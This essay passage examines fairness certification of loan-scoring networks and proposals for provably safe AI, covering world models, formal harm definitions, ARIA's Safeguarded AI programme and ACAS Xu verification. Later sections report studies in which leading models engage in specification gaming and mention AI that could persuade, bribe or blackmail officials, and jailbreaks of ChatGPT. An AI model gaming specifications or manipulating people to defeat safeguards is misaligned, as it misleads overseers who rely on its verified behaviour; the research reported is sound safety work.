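The metric stays fixed throughout, so the certificate doesn't help with the charity's complaint. For loan applicants with incomes between 0.45 and 0.9, the worst gap is never above 0.10 under the bank's metric, but it is always at least 0.26 under the charity's. The average under the charity's metric therefore exceeds 0.15 for any mix of these applicants. The bank can estimate γ by comparing regions, but it can't learn from such comparisons how far its metric is from the right one.

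### Revising the metric from counterexamples

Ilvento's arbiters must give some distances as numbers, but in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) an auditor need only report an unfairly treated pair. A bank could combine this with a verifier by showing people the worst pair, recording whether they object, changing the metric and verifying again.

Suppose the bank starts from the charity's metric. The verifier returns two applicants with incomes of 0.6 and 0.5 and tenures of 1 and 0, who score 0.56 and 0.10. The panel doesn't object, because 20 years at an address seems a real difference from none. The bank then counts applicants as similar only if their tenures are within 0.5, or ten years, of each other. The verifier now returns a pair with tenures of 0.5 and 0 and scores of 0.36 and 0.10, and this time the panel objects. The bank keeps the limit and cuts the network's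 weight on tenure to 0.18, which reduces the worst gap to 0.15, and the network passes.

Two answers settled a question that the parties could not settle in the abstract, but the bank still had to generalise from them. Nobody asked the panel about a difference of 14 years, for example, and it might have objected to that too. An objection is also specific to the scores shown. Bechavod (2024) points out in *Monotone Individual Fairness* that if an auditor objects to scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the learner can't tell whether the auditor would object to a smaller gap. The bank should therefore record the scores with each answer. In Bechavod's model, an objection means that the auditor's distance is less than the gap minus the allowance, and silence means that it is not.

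The choice of starting metric also matters. If the bank had started with its own, the network would have passed at once, with no counterexample to show anyone, and the charity's complaint would never have come up. Counterexamples can show that a metric is too strict, but to find out whether it is too lenient, the bank has to show people pairs that count as different under its metric. One way to find such pairs is to run the verifier under rival metrics.

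When a panel has several members, how they report their objections also matters. Bechavod proves that, under any voting rule where an extra objection can't cancel a violation, the verdict on each pair still depends on one auditor's distance or is fixed at always or never objecting. But if each member reports only one pair, a shared objection can go unnoticed, because three members who all object to the same pair might each report a different one they also object to. Unless a member has a veto, Bechavod therefore needs every member's verdict on every pair, which means 1,225 pairs for 50 applicants.

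Bechavod's example is a public lender that periodically hires panels of financial experts and ethicists. In each round, the lender scores new applicants, a panel reports any violation and the lender updates its policy. Over T rounds, the number of rounds with violations grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), so the guaranteed limit on their share halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. This guarantee is about learning over time and doesn't certify any particular policy for future applicants.

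Bechavod's paper and the one with Roth contain proofs but no trials with real panels. Studies with people have tested parts of the process. Jung and colleagues collected people's judgments about pairs before training their classifiers, so participants never saw a verifier's counterexamples. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), stakeholders stated their preferences individually and then negotiated as a team, but only about which fairness measures to use. None of these studies shows whether people would raise fewer objections after a few rounds of verification or find new ones with each new network.

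### What a certificate should disclose

Publishing the metric helps critics only if the certificate gives them enough detail to argue with. For the original loan network it could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | ReLU(0.6·income + 0.4·tenure − 0.2) |
| Decision rule | Loans for scores above 0.35; the proof doesn't cover this step |
| Metric | The larger of the income and tenure differences; 1 means £100,000 a year or 20 years; group membership ignored |
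| Tolerances | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.15 |
| Domain | Incomes and tenures from 0 to 1 |
| Worst similar pair | (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5), scoring 0.40 and 0.30 |
| Rejected metric: income only | (0.6, 1) and (0.5, 0), scoring 0.56 and 0.10 |
| Rejected metric: tenure only | (1, 1) and (0, 0.9), scoring 0.80 and 0.16 |
| Objections | Who objected, to which pairs and scores, and why |
| Choice of metric | Who decided, by what rule, and for what reasons |

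The verifier needs only the first six entries, and the decision rule is included only to mark the limit of the proof. Listing the rejected metrics lets the charity cite a specific pair without running a verifier. If the bank combined several metrics, the last entry should give the weights or the voting rule, since a reader can't infer them from the word "certified". The reasons matter because they can go out of date. If landlords stopped discriminating, the charity's case for ignoring tenure would weaken as new tenures built up, but a later reader could recognise this only if the certificate recorded why the charity had objected.

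## What would a specification have to say in provably safe AI?

The bank's certificate covers one short formula and a guarantee about pairs of applicants. Some AI researchers hope to prove much broader guarantees about far more capable systems, including ones that plan and act on their own. A verifier can't check an obvious candidate such as "the system does not harm people" until someone expresses it in mathematics.

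### A guarantee relative to a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a family of proposals they call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that tests can't justify enough confidence in a system that could cause a catastrophe, because testers may miss a flaw that an attacker later finds. Their example is ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day.

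Every proposal for provably safe AI has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or proves a limit on the probability of a violation.

The loan certificate needed no world model because it concerned only scores. Suppose the bank instead wanted to promise that its loans won't leave people with debts they can't repay. Keeping that promise depends on what happens after the program decides, so the proof would need a model of how borrowers earn money, spend it and lose their jobs.

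In the formal version, a policy π is the system's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. For each state of the world and each action, a world model m gives one or more probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model. If that number is the probability of harming someone, the verifier has to show that

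ψ(π, m) ≤ r,

where r is the highest acceptable risk. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. They consider it an advantage of their approach that regulators and the public could inspect the assumptions and challenge them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no world model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Level 2 uses machine learning to generate causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. At level 3 human experts have fully audited the causal models, and at level 4 someone has proved that the models are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world.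 One system can mix levels, for example by combining an exact model of its sensors with a looser one of the people around it.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest specifying a set of ways each person might behave and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is cautious, but it can rule out almost everything useful. If the bank's model allowed that any borrower might fail to repay, no proof could show that a loan was harmless.

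### Where specifications come from

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade specifications by how much safety they would provide if people could implement them successfully.

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by their intuitions and preferences |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
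| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want in every context |

A rule that nobody can log in to a computer without a valid password fits level 3. A general ban on harm would need a higher level. At level 4, for instance, a neural network trained on examples that people had labelled might classify which situations count as harm. The logic around the network would be exact, but the guarantee would depend on the labellers' judgments and on how the network extended them to new cases.

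Some researchers try to learn the whole specification from data. In reward learning, a program observes evidence such as a person's choices and fits a numerical measure of what the person wants. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data can't identify a unique measure, even in unlimited amounts. A borrower who always repays early may dislike debt or may only want to save interest, and her repayments fit both explanations. The fitted measure is also usually hard to interpret, so people would struggle to audit it.

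Another option is to replace harm with something easier to measure, such as complaints to the bank, which probably rise when its loans hurt people. But a program strongly optimised to minimise complaints might learn to lend to people who rarely complain. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. More capable systems need more accurate specifications.

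Engineers can sometimes avoid a difficult definition by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody has exactly defined what it means for a self-driving car to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but a collision is much easier to define. Engineers could also make a specification stricter than necessary, for example by requiring that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world.

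Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a game in which an AI system and a human receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The AI has to learn the reward from the human's behaviour, and a verifier could check that the AI benefits the human. But the game has only one human player, so it gives no way to decide between people who want different things.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend their approach by pointing out that most work on AI safety needs some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to proofs. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates give different verdicts, but people would still have to decide which verdict was right.

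### A formal definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues give a definition of harm along the lines of one that Beckers and colleagues proposed in 2022. It starts from a causal model and adds two things. Each outcome o gets a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for how good it is, and the model includes a default utility d, which represents what is normal in the situation. An event X = x, with actual outcome o, causes harm if there are an alternative event X = x′ and an outcome o′ such that

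- u(o) < d,
- u(o) < u(o′), and
- X = x rather than X = x′ causes o rather than o′.

In the simplest version, the last condition means that o′ would have happened if X had been x′.

The loan applicant with an income of 0.6 and a tenure of 0.3 scores 0.28, and the bank refuses her because it lends only above 0.35. We assume her utility is 0.5 without a loan, 0.8 if she gets one and repays it, and 0.2 if she gets one and can't repay. The table applies the definition with two different values of d.

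| Bank's action | Could she repay? | Her utility | Utility under the other action | Harm if d = 0.5? | Harm if d = 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | yes | 0.5 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| Refuse | no | 0.5 | 0.2 | no | no |
| Lend | yes | 0.8 | 0.5 | no | no |
| Lend | no | 0.2 | 0.5 | yes | yes |

Setting d at 0.5 treats having no loan as normal, so a refusal never counts as harm, and a bank that refused everyone would pass. Someone who thinks people in the applicant's position can normally borrow might set d at 0.6, and then refusing an applicant who could have repaid counts as harm. Under the definition, d depends on context, but the definition doesn't determine the value of d.

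A do-nothing baseline may not be neutral. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". For the bank, doing nothing means not lending, so this baseline favours d = 0.5. For other systems it is unclear what doing nothing would be. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving self-driving car would be dangerous.

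The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. Suppose the applicant couldn't repay the full loan but could repay a smaller one, which would give her a utility of 0.65. With d at 0.6, refusing her counts as harmless if the full loan is the only alternative in the model, but harmful if the model also includes the smaller loan.

The causal model has to predict what would have happened to her under the other action, which the bank never observes. One analyst might assume that 90% of refused applicants would have repaid and another that 40% would have. With d at 0.6, the first would put the probability that a refusal causes harm at 0.9 and the second at 0.4. The bank could learn the average rate by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse, but it still wouldn't know which of the applicants it did refuse would have repaid.

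Other lenders complicate the causal question. Suppose a rival would have given her the same unaffordable loan if the bank had refused. She would have been just as badly off, so the bank did no harm under the simple version of the last condition. The rival could use the same defence. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a full definition of causation is more complicated, and a specification writer would need one that handles such cases.

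Real decisions also involve risk. If the applicant has a 90% chance of being able to repay, lending has a 10% chance of causing harm. If the acceptable risk r is 5%, the bank may not lend to her. It may refuse her if d is 0.5, but if d is 0.6, refusing has a 90% chance of causing harm, so neither action is acceptable. Limiting the risk to each person also doesn't put the same limit on the chance that someone is harmed. Among 20 such borrowers, each with an independent 10% chance of failing to repay, the probability that at least one is harmed is about 88%.

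The definition only classifies events as harmful or not, so someone must separately decide how to weigh a small loss against losing a home, and one person's loss against another's gain. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a model can combine several outcomes into one variable without loss of generality. This is true mathematically, but whoever assigns a utility to the combined outcome still has to do the weighing. Suppose two applicants could both repay, the bank has money for only one loan, and d is 0.6. The applicant who gets the loan has a utility of 0.8 and the other has 0.5. If the model uses the average, 0.65, the bank harms nobody. If the model assesses each applicant separately, lending to either one harms the other.

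Dalrymple and colleagues allow a distribution over specifications when no single one is adequate. The bank could give credence c to d = 0.6 and the rest to d = 0.5. For the applicant with a 90% chance of repaying, the average probability of harm is then 0.9c if the bank refuses and 0.1 if it lends. Lending is safer once c exceeds one ninth. The bank can calculate with moral uncertainty this way, but the answer depends on c, which loan data cannot determine.

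Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that putting it into a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### Deriving ethics from reason

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, want to avoid choices like these. They argue that aligning AI with human values has no well-defined target because people disagree about morality, and that harmonising existing ethical systems would take decades or centuries. They also doubt that human values suit machines. For example, people protect life strongly because nobody can restart it, but an AI system might have backup copies.

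Kornai and colleagues propose relying on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as their own. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose and reasons consistently must accept this principle, because denying it is self-contradictory. If he was right, the principle would bind AI systems too, and a system that became better at reasoning would grasp it more firmly. Kornai and colleagues report that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised the argument in 2019 so that a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks proofs, could check it.

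A checked proof establishes that the conclusion follows from the premises and definitions, but a critic can still reject the premises or the definitions. The principle also needs interpretation before anyone can verify a system against it. A loan might give an applicant more freedom now and leave her worse off in five years, so someone must decide how to compare freedom with well-being.

Kornai and colleagues list hard problems that any safe system should at least be able to reason about, including comparisons between different kinds of benefit. For example, a medical treatment may help the lungs but damage the kidneys, and they say any exchange rate between such effects is usually arbitrary. They also describe two wealthy parents, one who wants the best private school for their child and one who believes in public education. A compromise between the two would be a low-quality private school,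 which neither parent wants.

Another problem for Kornai and colleagues is whether reasoning would control what the system does. A person can know they shouldn't eat another slice of cheesecake and still eat it, and an AI system might likewise prove Gewirth's principle and act against it. They propose experimenting with different designs in a closed environment where the systems can only prove theorems. They describe much of their programme as a research plan, so it isn't yet an alternative to specifying human values.

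### Starting with rules that few people dispute

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) suggest that engineers first prove simple properties, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, and leave until later the work of formalising the hardest specifications, like "don't drive humanity extinct".

Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification. An AI system would discover the algorithm and write the code and the proof. A simple checker, which the AI isn't allowed to write, would then confirm the proof. Nobody would need to trust the AI, because even a superintelligent system can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem. People would still write the specification, with help from AI to make it complete.

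Secure hardware would enforce the result. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine chips that run only programs that come with a proof, and drones, robots and DNA synthesisers that check a formal rule, which they call a "provable contract", before each action. A "meta-contract" would govern how people create and change these rules, for example by setting a voting procedure. At the highest level, it might encode basic human values. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the system to drug regulation, in which society agrees on standards and companies must show they meet them.

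They illustrate the plan with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and orders its DNA from a laboratory. In their proposed infrastructure, the design program, the computer chips and the synthesiser would each require a proof of safety, so the attack would fail at several stages.

But what the synthesiser has to prove depends on the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If experts supply a list of sequences, this rule is precise, although an attacker might use a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. They also describe a more ambitious system that would reject any sequence that could be used to make a pathogen or toxic substance, and accept sequences that help people flourish. That rule would cover new threats, but it requires a model of how molecules cause disease and a decision about research with both medical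 and military uses.

Even the rule about credentials does not address how an attacker might obtain them. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that a powerful AI system could persuade, bribe or blackmail people. If an official gives up a password under threat, the attacker has valid credentials and can log in without violating the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful system may find it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said he meant "provable" in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. The argument about finite states gives a good reason to look for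 proofs of properties that people have already written down, but a proof doesn't protect anyone from harm that the property doesn't cover.

### Can anyone model enough of the world?

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if someone built a safe AI system, nobody could prove it safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. He says that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and that any design simple enough to prove safe would probably need an impossible amount of computing power. Another researcher it quotes thinks it is most likely impossible to prove any non-trivial property of an extremely complex system.

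This is probably too strong as a claim about all complex systems. Tegmark and Omohundro point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which people formally verified with "gargantuan effort". They also expect that most provably safe systems won't be neural networks, because AI could rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code that is easier to verify. But an operating system has a much clearer job than an AI agent that gives medical advice or manages a company.

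Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry about physics by noting that current theories seem completely accurate in some domains. A specification could require the system to stay within those domains. But they concede that a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells, which someone has to measure.

They have three replies to the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

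(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this is about 90% if ε is 0.0001 and about 37% if ε is 0.001. The formula is useful for short tasks, but for long ones the guarantee depends heavily on ε, which people have to estimate for situations that may never have occurred. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how long a system runs before someone verifies it again, and switching to a backup system if observations contradict the model.

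They also argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs to predict only whether one plan will work, while a verifier must account for every relevant side effect of everything the system might do. The system might also act on knowledge that nobody can extract in a form people can audit.

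Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a weaker defence of the word "guaranteed", because readers may not realise how much the guarantee depends on them. They recommend using proofs alongside tests and other methods, and expect limited proofs to be valuable even if the most ambitious ones turn out to be impossible.

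### What people have built so far

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has backed the idea with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI programme, originally led by Dalrymple, set out in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would check the AI's outputs before anyone used them.

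The programme soon relaxed what counted as a guarantee. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) accepted not only proven limits on risk but also estimates that are certain to be correct only in the long run, if they also involve adversarial training. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and say that a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above. ARIA's broader definition starts at level 7, where a verifier would cover every input if it ran forever, but there is no way to tell how much it has missed when it stops.

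In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the project would have developed were likely to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the money into software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

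In the first half of 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme also dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than offering it as a general chatbot. It said events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, added that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The existing first-phase projects continued, including one in which researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

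The new focus has a precedent. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

In May 2026, ARIA invited teams to build verified security software, offering each £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* funding notice. Another team would try to break the software. In September, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme opened a further call for software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". ARIA had yet to announce the winners of the May call, so it is too early to judge the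 results.

AI systems have made more measurable progress at writing verified code. In the November talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that when people supplied both the code and the specification, AI proved the code correct in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year earlier. When people supplied only the specification and AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. AI has improved quickly since, so today's rates are probably higher. Tegmark's team was also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

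These percentages measure how often AI can satisfy a specification, not how often the specification is right. For example, Kornai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a script to delete every file in one folder that also appears in another, and it wrote a correct one. But if the user enters the same folder twice by mistake, the script deletes everything in it, and a proof that the script does what the user asked would not prevent this.

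The specifications in these projects mostly concern security, where people disagree less about the goal, although someone still has to decide who is authorised to do what. None of the projects verifies a system against a general definition of harm. The fairness certificates for small networks are closer to verifying a disputed social value than anything ARIA or Tegmark has reported.

ARIA has also funded research on how to choose specifications. In a £3.4 million call under its *Safeguarded AI* programme, it asked how groups could deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risks. It chose six teams from fields including economics, law and philosophy to develop deliberation procedures, legal frameworks and mathematical methods. A separate part of the programme explores ways to help people understand and audit specifications. Ammann explains that as proving scales up, trust comes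 to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her 2026 plan still lists eliciting and combining people's preferences among the open challenges.

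## How far do the lessons of fairness certification apply to provably safe AI?

The bank's certificate could not end the dispute over its loans because people disagreed about the specification. A proof that an AI system is safe also needs a specification, but it might not face the same problem, because people may agree more about safety than about fairness and engineers may be able to test their assumptions. ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid other aircraft, is a good test of the comparison because hardly anyone disputes its purpose and researchers have been trying to verify neural networks from an early prototype of it since 2017.

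### The same proof method

Verifiers treat fairness and safety properties in much the same way. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) expresses fairness, robustness and several other properties in one format. Copies of the main network run side by side, as in the product network, while small auxiliary networks generate the inputs and check the results. To switch to another property, an engineer replaces the auxiliary networks and keeps the verifier.

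The weaknesses of verifiers carry over too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that still includes the ACAS Xu networks. Because computers round numbers, the organisers used to accept counterexamples that narrowly missed a specification's conditions. One verifier could then prove a property while another "disproved" it, with both counted as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly. Eight of the 13 tools still gave at least one wrong answer or left out a counterexample, although the winner did so only once while settling 3,164 queries.

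### Matching the parts in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu advises a drone to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is "clear of conflict". Its designers computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder.

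*Reluplex* (2017) presents the Reluplex verifier and tests ten properties of these networks. One is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is approaching from directly ahead. The verifier proved this for all 42 networks it checked.

The specification plays the role that the similarity metric played for the bank, and it can be wrong in a similar way. Another of the ten properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks, but the researchers report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A different counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the table, which the researchers planned to fix by retraining. In both cases, people had to decide whether the rule or the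 network was at fault.

These decisions were easier than the bank's because everyone involved wanted the aircraft to stay apart without unnecessary turns. But a developer who can call any violation acceptable can get any network approved, much as a bank that chooses its own tolerances can always get a certificate.

A world model corresponds to the causal model in counterfactual fairness. The rule about an intruder directly ahead covers a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft collide depends on how they move over many seconds. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) argues that verification must therefore include the aircraft's motion, and verifies two simplified systems this way.

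Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to do the same for the ACAS Xu networks. Their model assumes perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from every situation in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards to see whether the aircraft could get there from a safe distance. They usually found such a path within a minute. In one case the drone was already moving out of the intruder's way when the system turned it back into danger. The earlier proof about an intruder directly ahead was still correct, but it did not rule out these near collisions.

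A safety verdict also depends on the model. Bak and Tran note that the system can clearly be unsafe if a faster intruder manoeuvres to cause a collision, which their model doesn't allow. But engineers can check a model of flight against real flights, whereas the bank's analysts had no such check on their counterfactuals. Engineers lose this advantage when the safety specification itself concerns what would have happened otherwise, as the formal definition of harm does.

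Finally, the operating conditions correspond to the bank's input domain. The loan network regained its certificate when the bank limited it to applicants with long tenures. After their first attempt at a proof failed, Bak and Tran limited it to drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). They then proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe at those speeds. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed again, and they found a near collision in the original system.

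The designers intended the system to work at speeds of 100 feet per second and above, so the certificate covers less than a fifth of the speed range. It leaves out slow drones, which were involved in many of the near collisions. The bank's narrower certificate likewise left out the newcomers who most needed it.

As Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, a system can monitor conditions on speed or income and switch to a backup when they no longer hold. But it could not detect that people had stopped accepting the bank's reasons for counting tenure.

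### Agreement about the goal

Even with a shared goal, designers have to make choices about values. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, study simplified versions of the collision-avoidance systems. They train a network to imitate the large table, check it at every point on a grid of situations, and store the correct advice for each point where the network is wrong. The combined system then agrees with the table at every grid point. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the data, so the list of corrections was short.

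Christensen and colleagues call the result "100% correct", but "correct" here means that it matches the table. The designers of ACAS X, the wider family of systems, wanted to prevent collisions while limiting unnecessary alerts, which add to pilots' workload. They had to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one collision. If they got this wrong, the combined system would reproduce the mistake.

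Another choice is who bears the risk. Bak and Tran point out that evaluators often simulate many flights with and without a collision avoidance system and compare the number of near collisions. A system can reduce the total and still steer one aircraft into a collision that would not otherwise have happened, much as a good group average can hide an applicant who was treated badly. Whether that is acceptable is partly a moral question.

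Still, these disagreements are narrower than the one between the bank and the housing charity. Someone who wants fewer false alarms and someone who wants more caution both count a collision as a failure, whereas the bank and the charity disagree about which loan decisions are failures.

### Modelling what happens next

A loan network gives the same score for the same few features. The ACAS Xu networks have even fewer inputs than most networks in the fairness studies, but each piece of advice changes the positions of the aircraft and therefore the networks' next inputs. One analysis of a simplified system, with both aircraft at fixed speeds, took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran proved safety at those speeds for the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute, but only by rounding the inputs and running the networks on every possible combination.

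*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that verifying a network together with a moving system remains harder than verifying the network alone, especially when the equations of motion are non-linear. An AI agent that negotiates contracts or manages a company is even harder to verify, because nobody has reliable equations for how people will respond to it.

### Meeting the specification and defeating its purpose

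A capable AI system may also engage in specification gaming, which means taking actions that score well on the stated measure but that its users don't want. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models in eight environments and found that all of the models did this. In four pairs of open-source models, training the model to reason by rewarding successful results raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Common countermeasures did not eliminate the problem.

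In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates of specification gaming ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The other study found some gaming in every leading model, so a model with a rate of zero on one set of tasks may still game specifications on others. Developers have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

This evidence comes from tests and scores rather than formal proofs, which would prevent some of the behaviour. A program that works only on the examples in a test suite can't be proved correct for every input. But a proof does not help if the specification leaves out something people want. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that almost no proxy, meaning a measure used in place of the real goal, is safe from this kind of exploitation.

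Fairness certification has a milder version of the problem. Training can produce a network that passes certification by giving nearly everyone the same label, but training changes only the network's weights, and an auditor can examine the network before the bank uses it. An agent, by contrast, can look for loopholes while it is acting in the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimise further. For example, the bank could require complaints to stay below a fixed rate instead of asking a program to minimise them. Below that rate, the program would gain nothing by avoiding more of the people who tend to complain.

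The problem changes when AI also writes the specification, because the AI may make it too weak. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by models that write verified programs. In 60 of them the specification was too weak, and the program often passed verification. Only four involved a specification that required almost nothing, so most of these failures look more like mistakes than attempts to cheat. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found similar errors, including specifications that accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor when the task ruled them out, so a verifier could approve a program that gave wrong answers.

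*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that passing verification is not always a sign of success. If the code is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail. In programming tasks, researchers can detect weak specifications by comparing them with a reference specification or known correct answers. The bank has neither for its metric, unless the parties already agree on some cases.

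### Five properties, from least to most disputed

The table starts with the least disputed property. The privacy bound is differential privacy, which is widely used and limits how much one person's data can affect what an analysis reveals.

| Property | What a proof would settle | What people would still argue about |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program never reads or writes memory outside the areas it may use | Whether the hardware works as assumed, and which other weaknesses matter |
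| Collision avoidance | The aircraft never come too close under the modelled conditions | How many false alarms to accept, and which manoeuvres to plan for |
| Privacy bound | Adding or removing one person's data makes no result more than k times as likely | How large k may be, and whether people need protection from conclusions about groups |
| No harm | In the model, the probability of harm stays below a limit | What counts as harm, compared with what, and how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain |
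| Fair treatment | Similar people, according to the metric, get similar scores | Who is similar, and whether similar treatment is enough |

The formal property of memory safety is close to what people want from it. The remaining doubts are mostly technical. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware. Engineers may disagree about whether such an attack is likely, but they would agree that a successful one is a failure.

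The privacy bound is precise, but its strength depends on k. If k is 1.1, one person's data can barely change what anyone learns. A company could truthfully advertise a proven privacy bound even with a k of 20,000, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. Even a small k does not prevent harmful conclusions about groups. If a study finds that people in a certain job die younger, an insurer could charge all of them more, including those who were not in the study.

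Fairness is arguably more contested than harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate because people disagree about borderline cases, but most people recognise a serious injury as harm. Disagreements about fairness often involve ordinary cases, like the loan applicants with different tenures. But anyone specifying a general ban on harm would have to decide whether an unfair refusal harms the applicant, which would raise much of the dispute about fairness again.

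A narrower property can reduce disagreement, but it will cover less of what people care about. One narrow rule requires a classifier to assign the same class to people who differ only in a sensitive attribute. Boetius and Leue call this rule overly simplistic because a developer can satisfy it by withholding the attribute from the classifier, as the bank does.

### Does an imperfect proof help or mislead?

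A proof can be worth having even when the specification is imperfect, because testing can miss rare failures. Bak and Tran ran repeated batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the same number that developers had used to evaluate the system. When the aircraft started at different heights, there were 0.07 near collisions per batch on average, so at least 93% of batches had none. Bak and Tran's method also found a near collision of this kind at a drone speed of 964 feet per second, while the fastest drone in any near collision found by simulation flew at 343.

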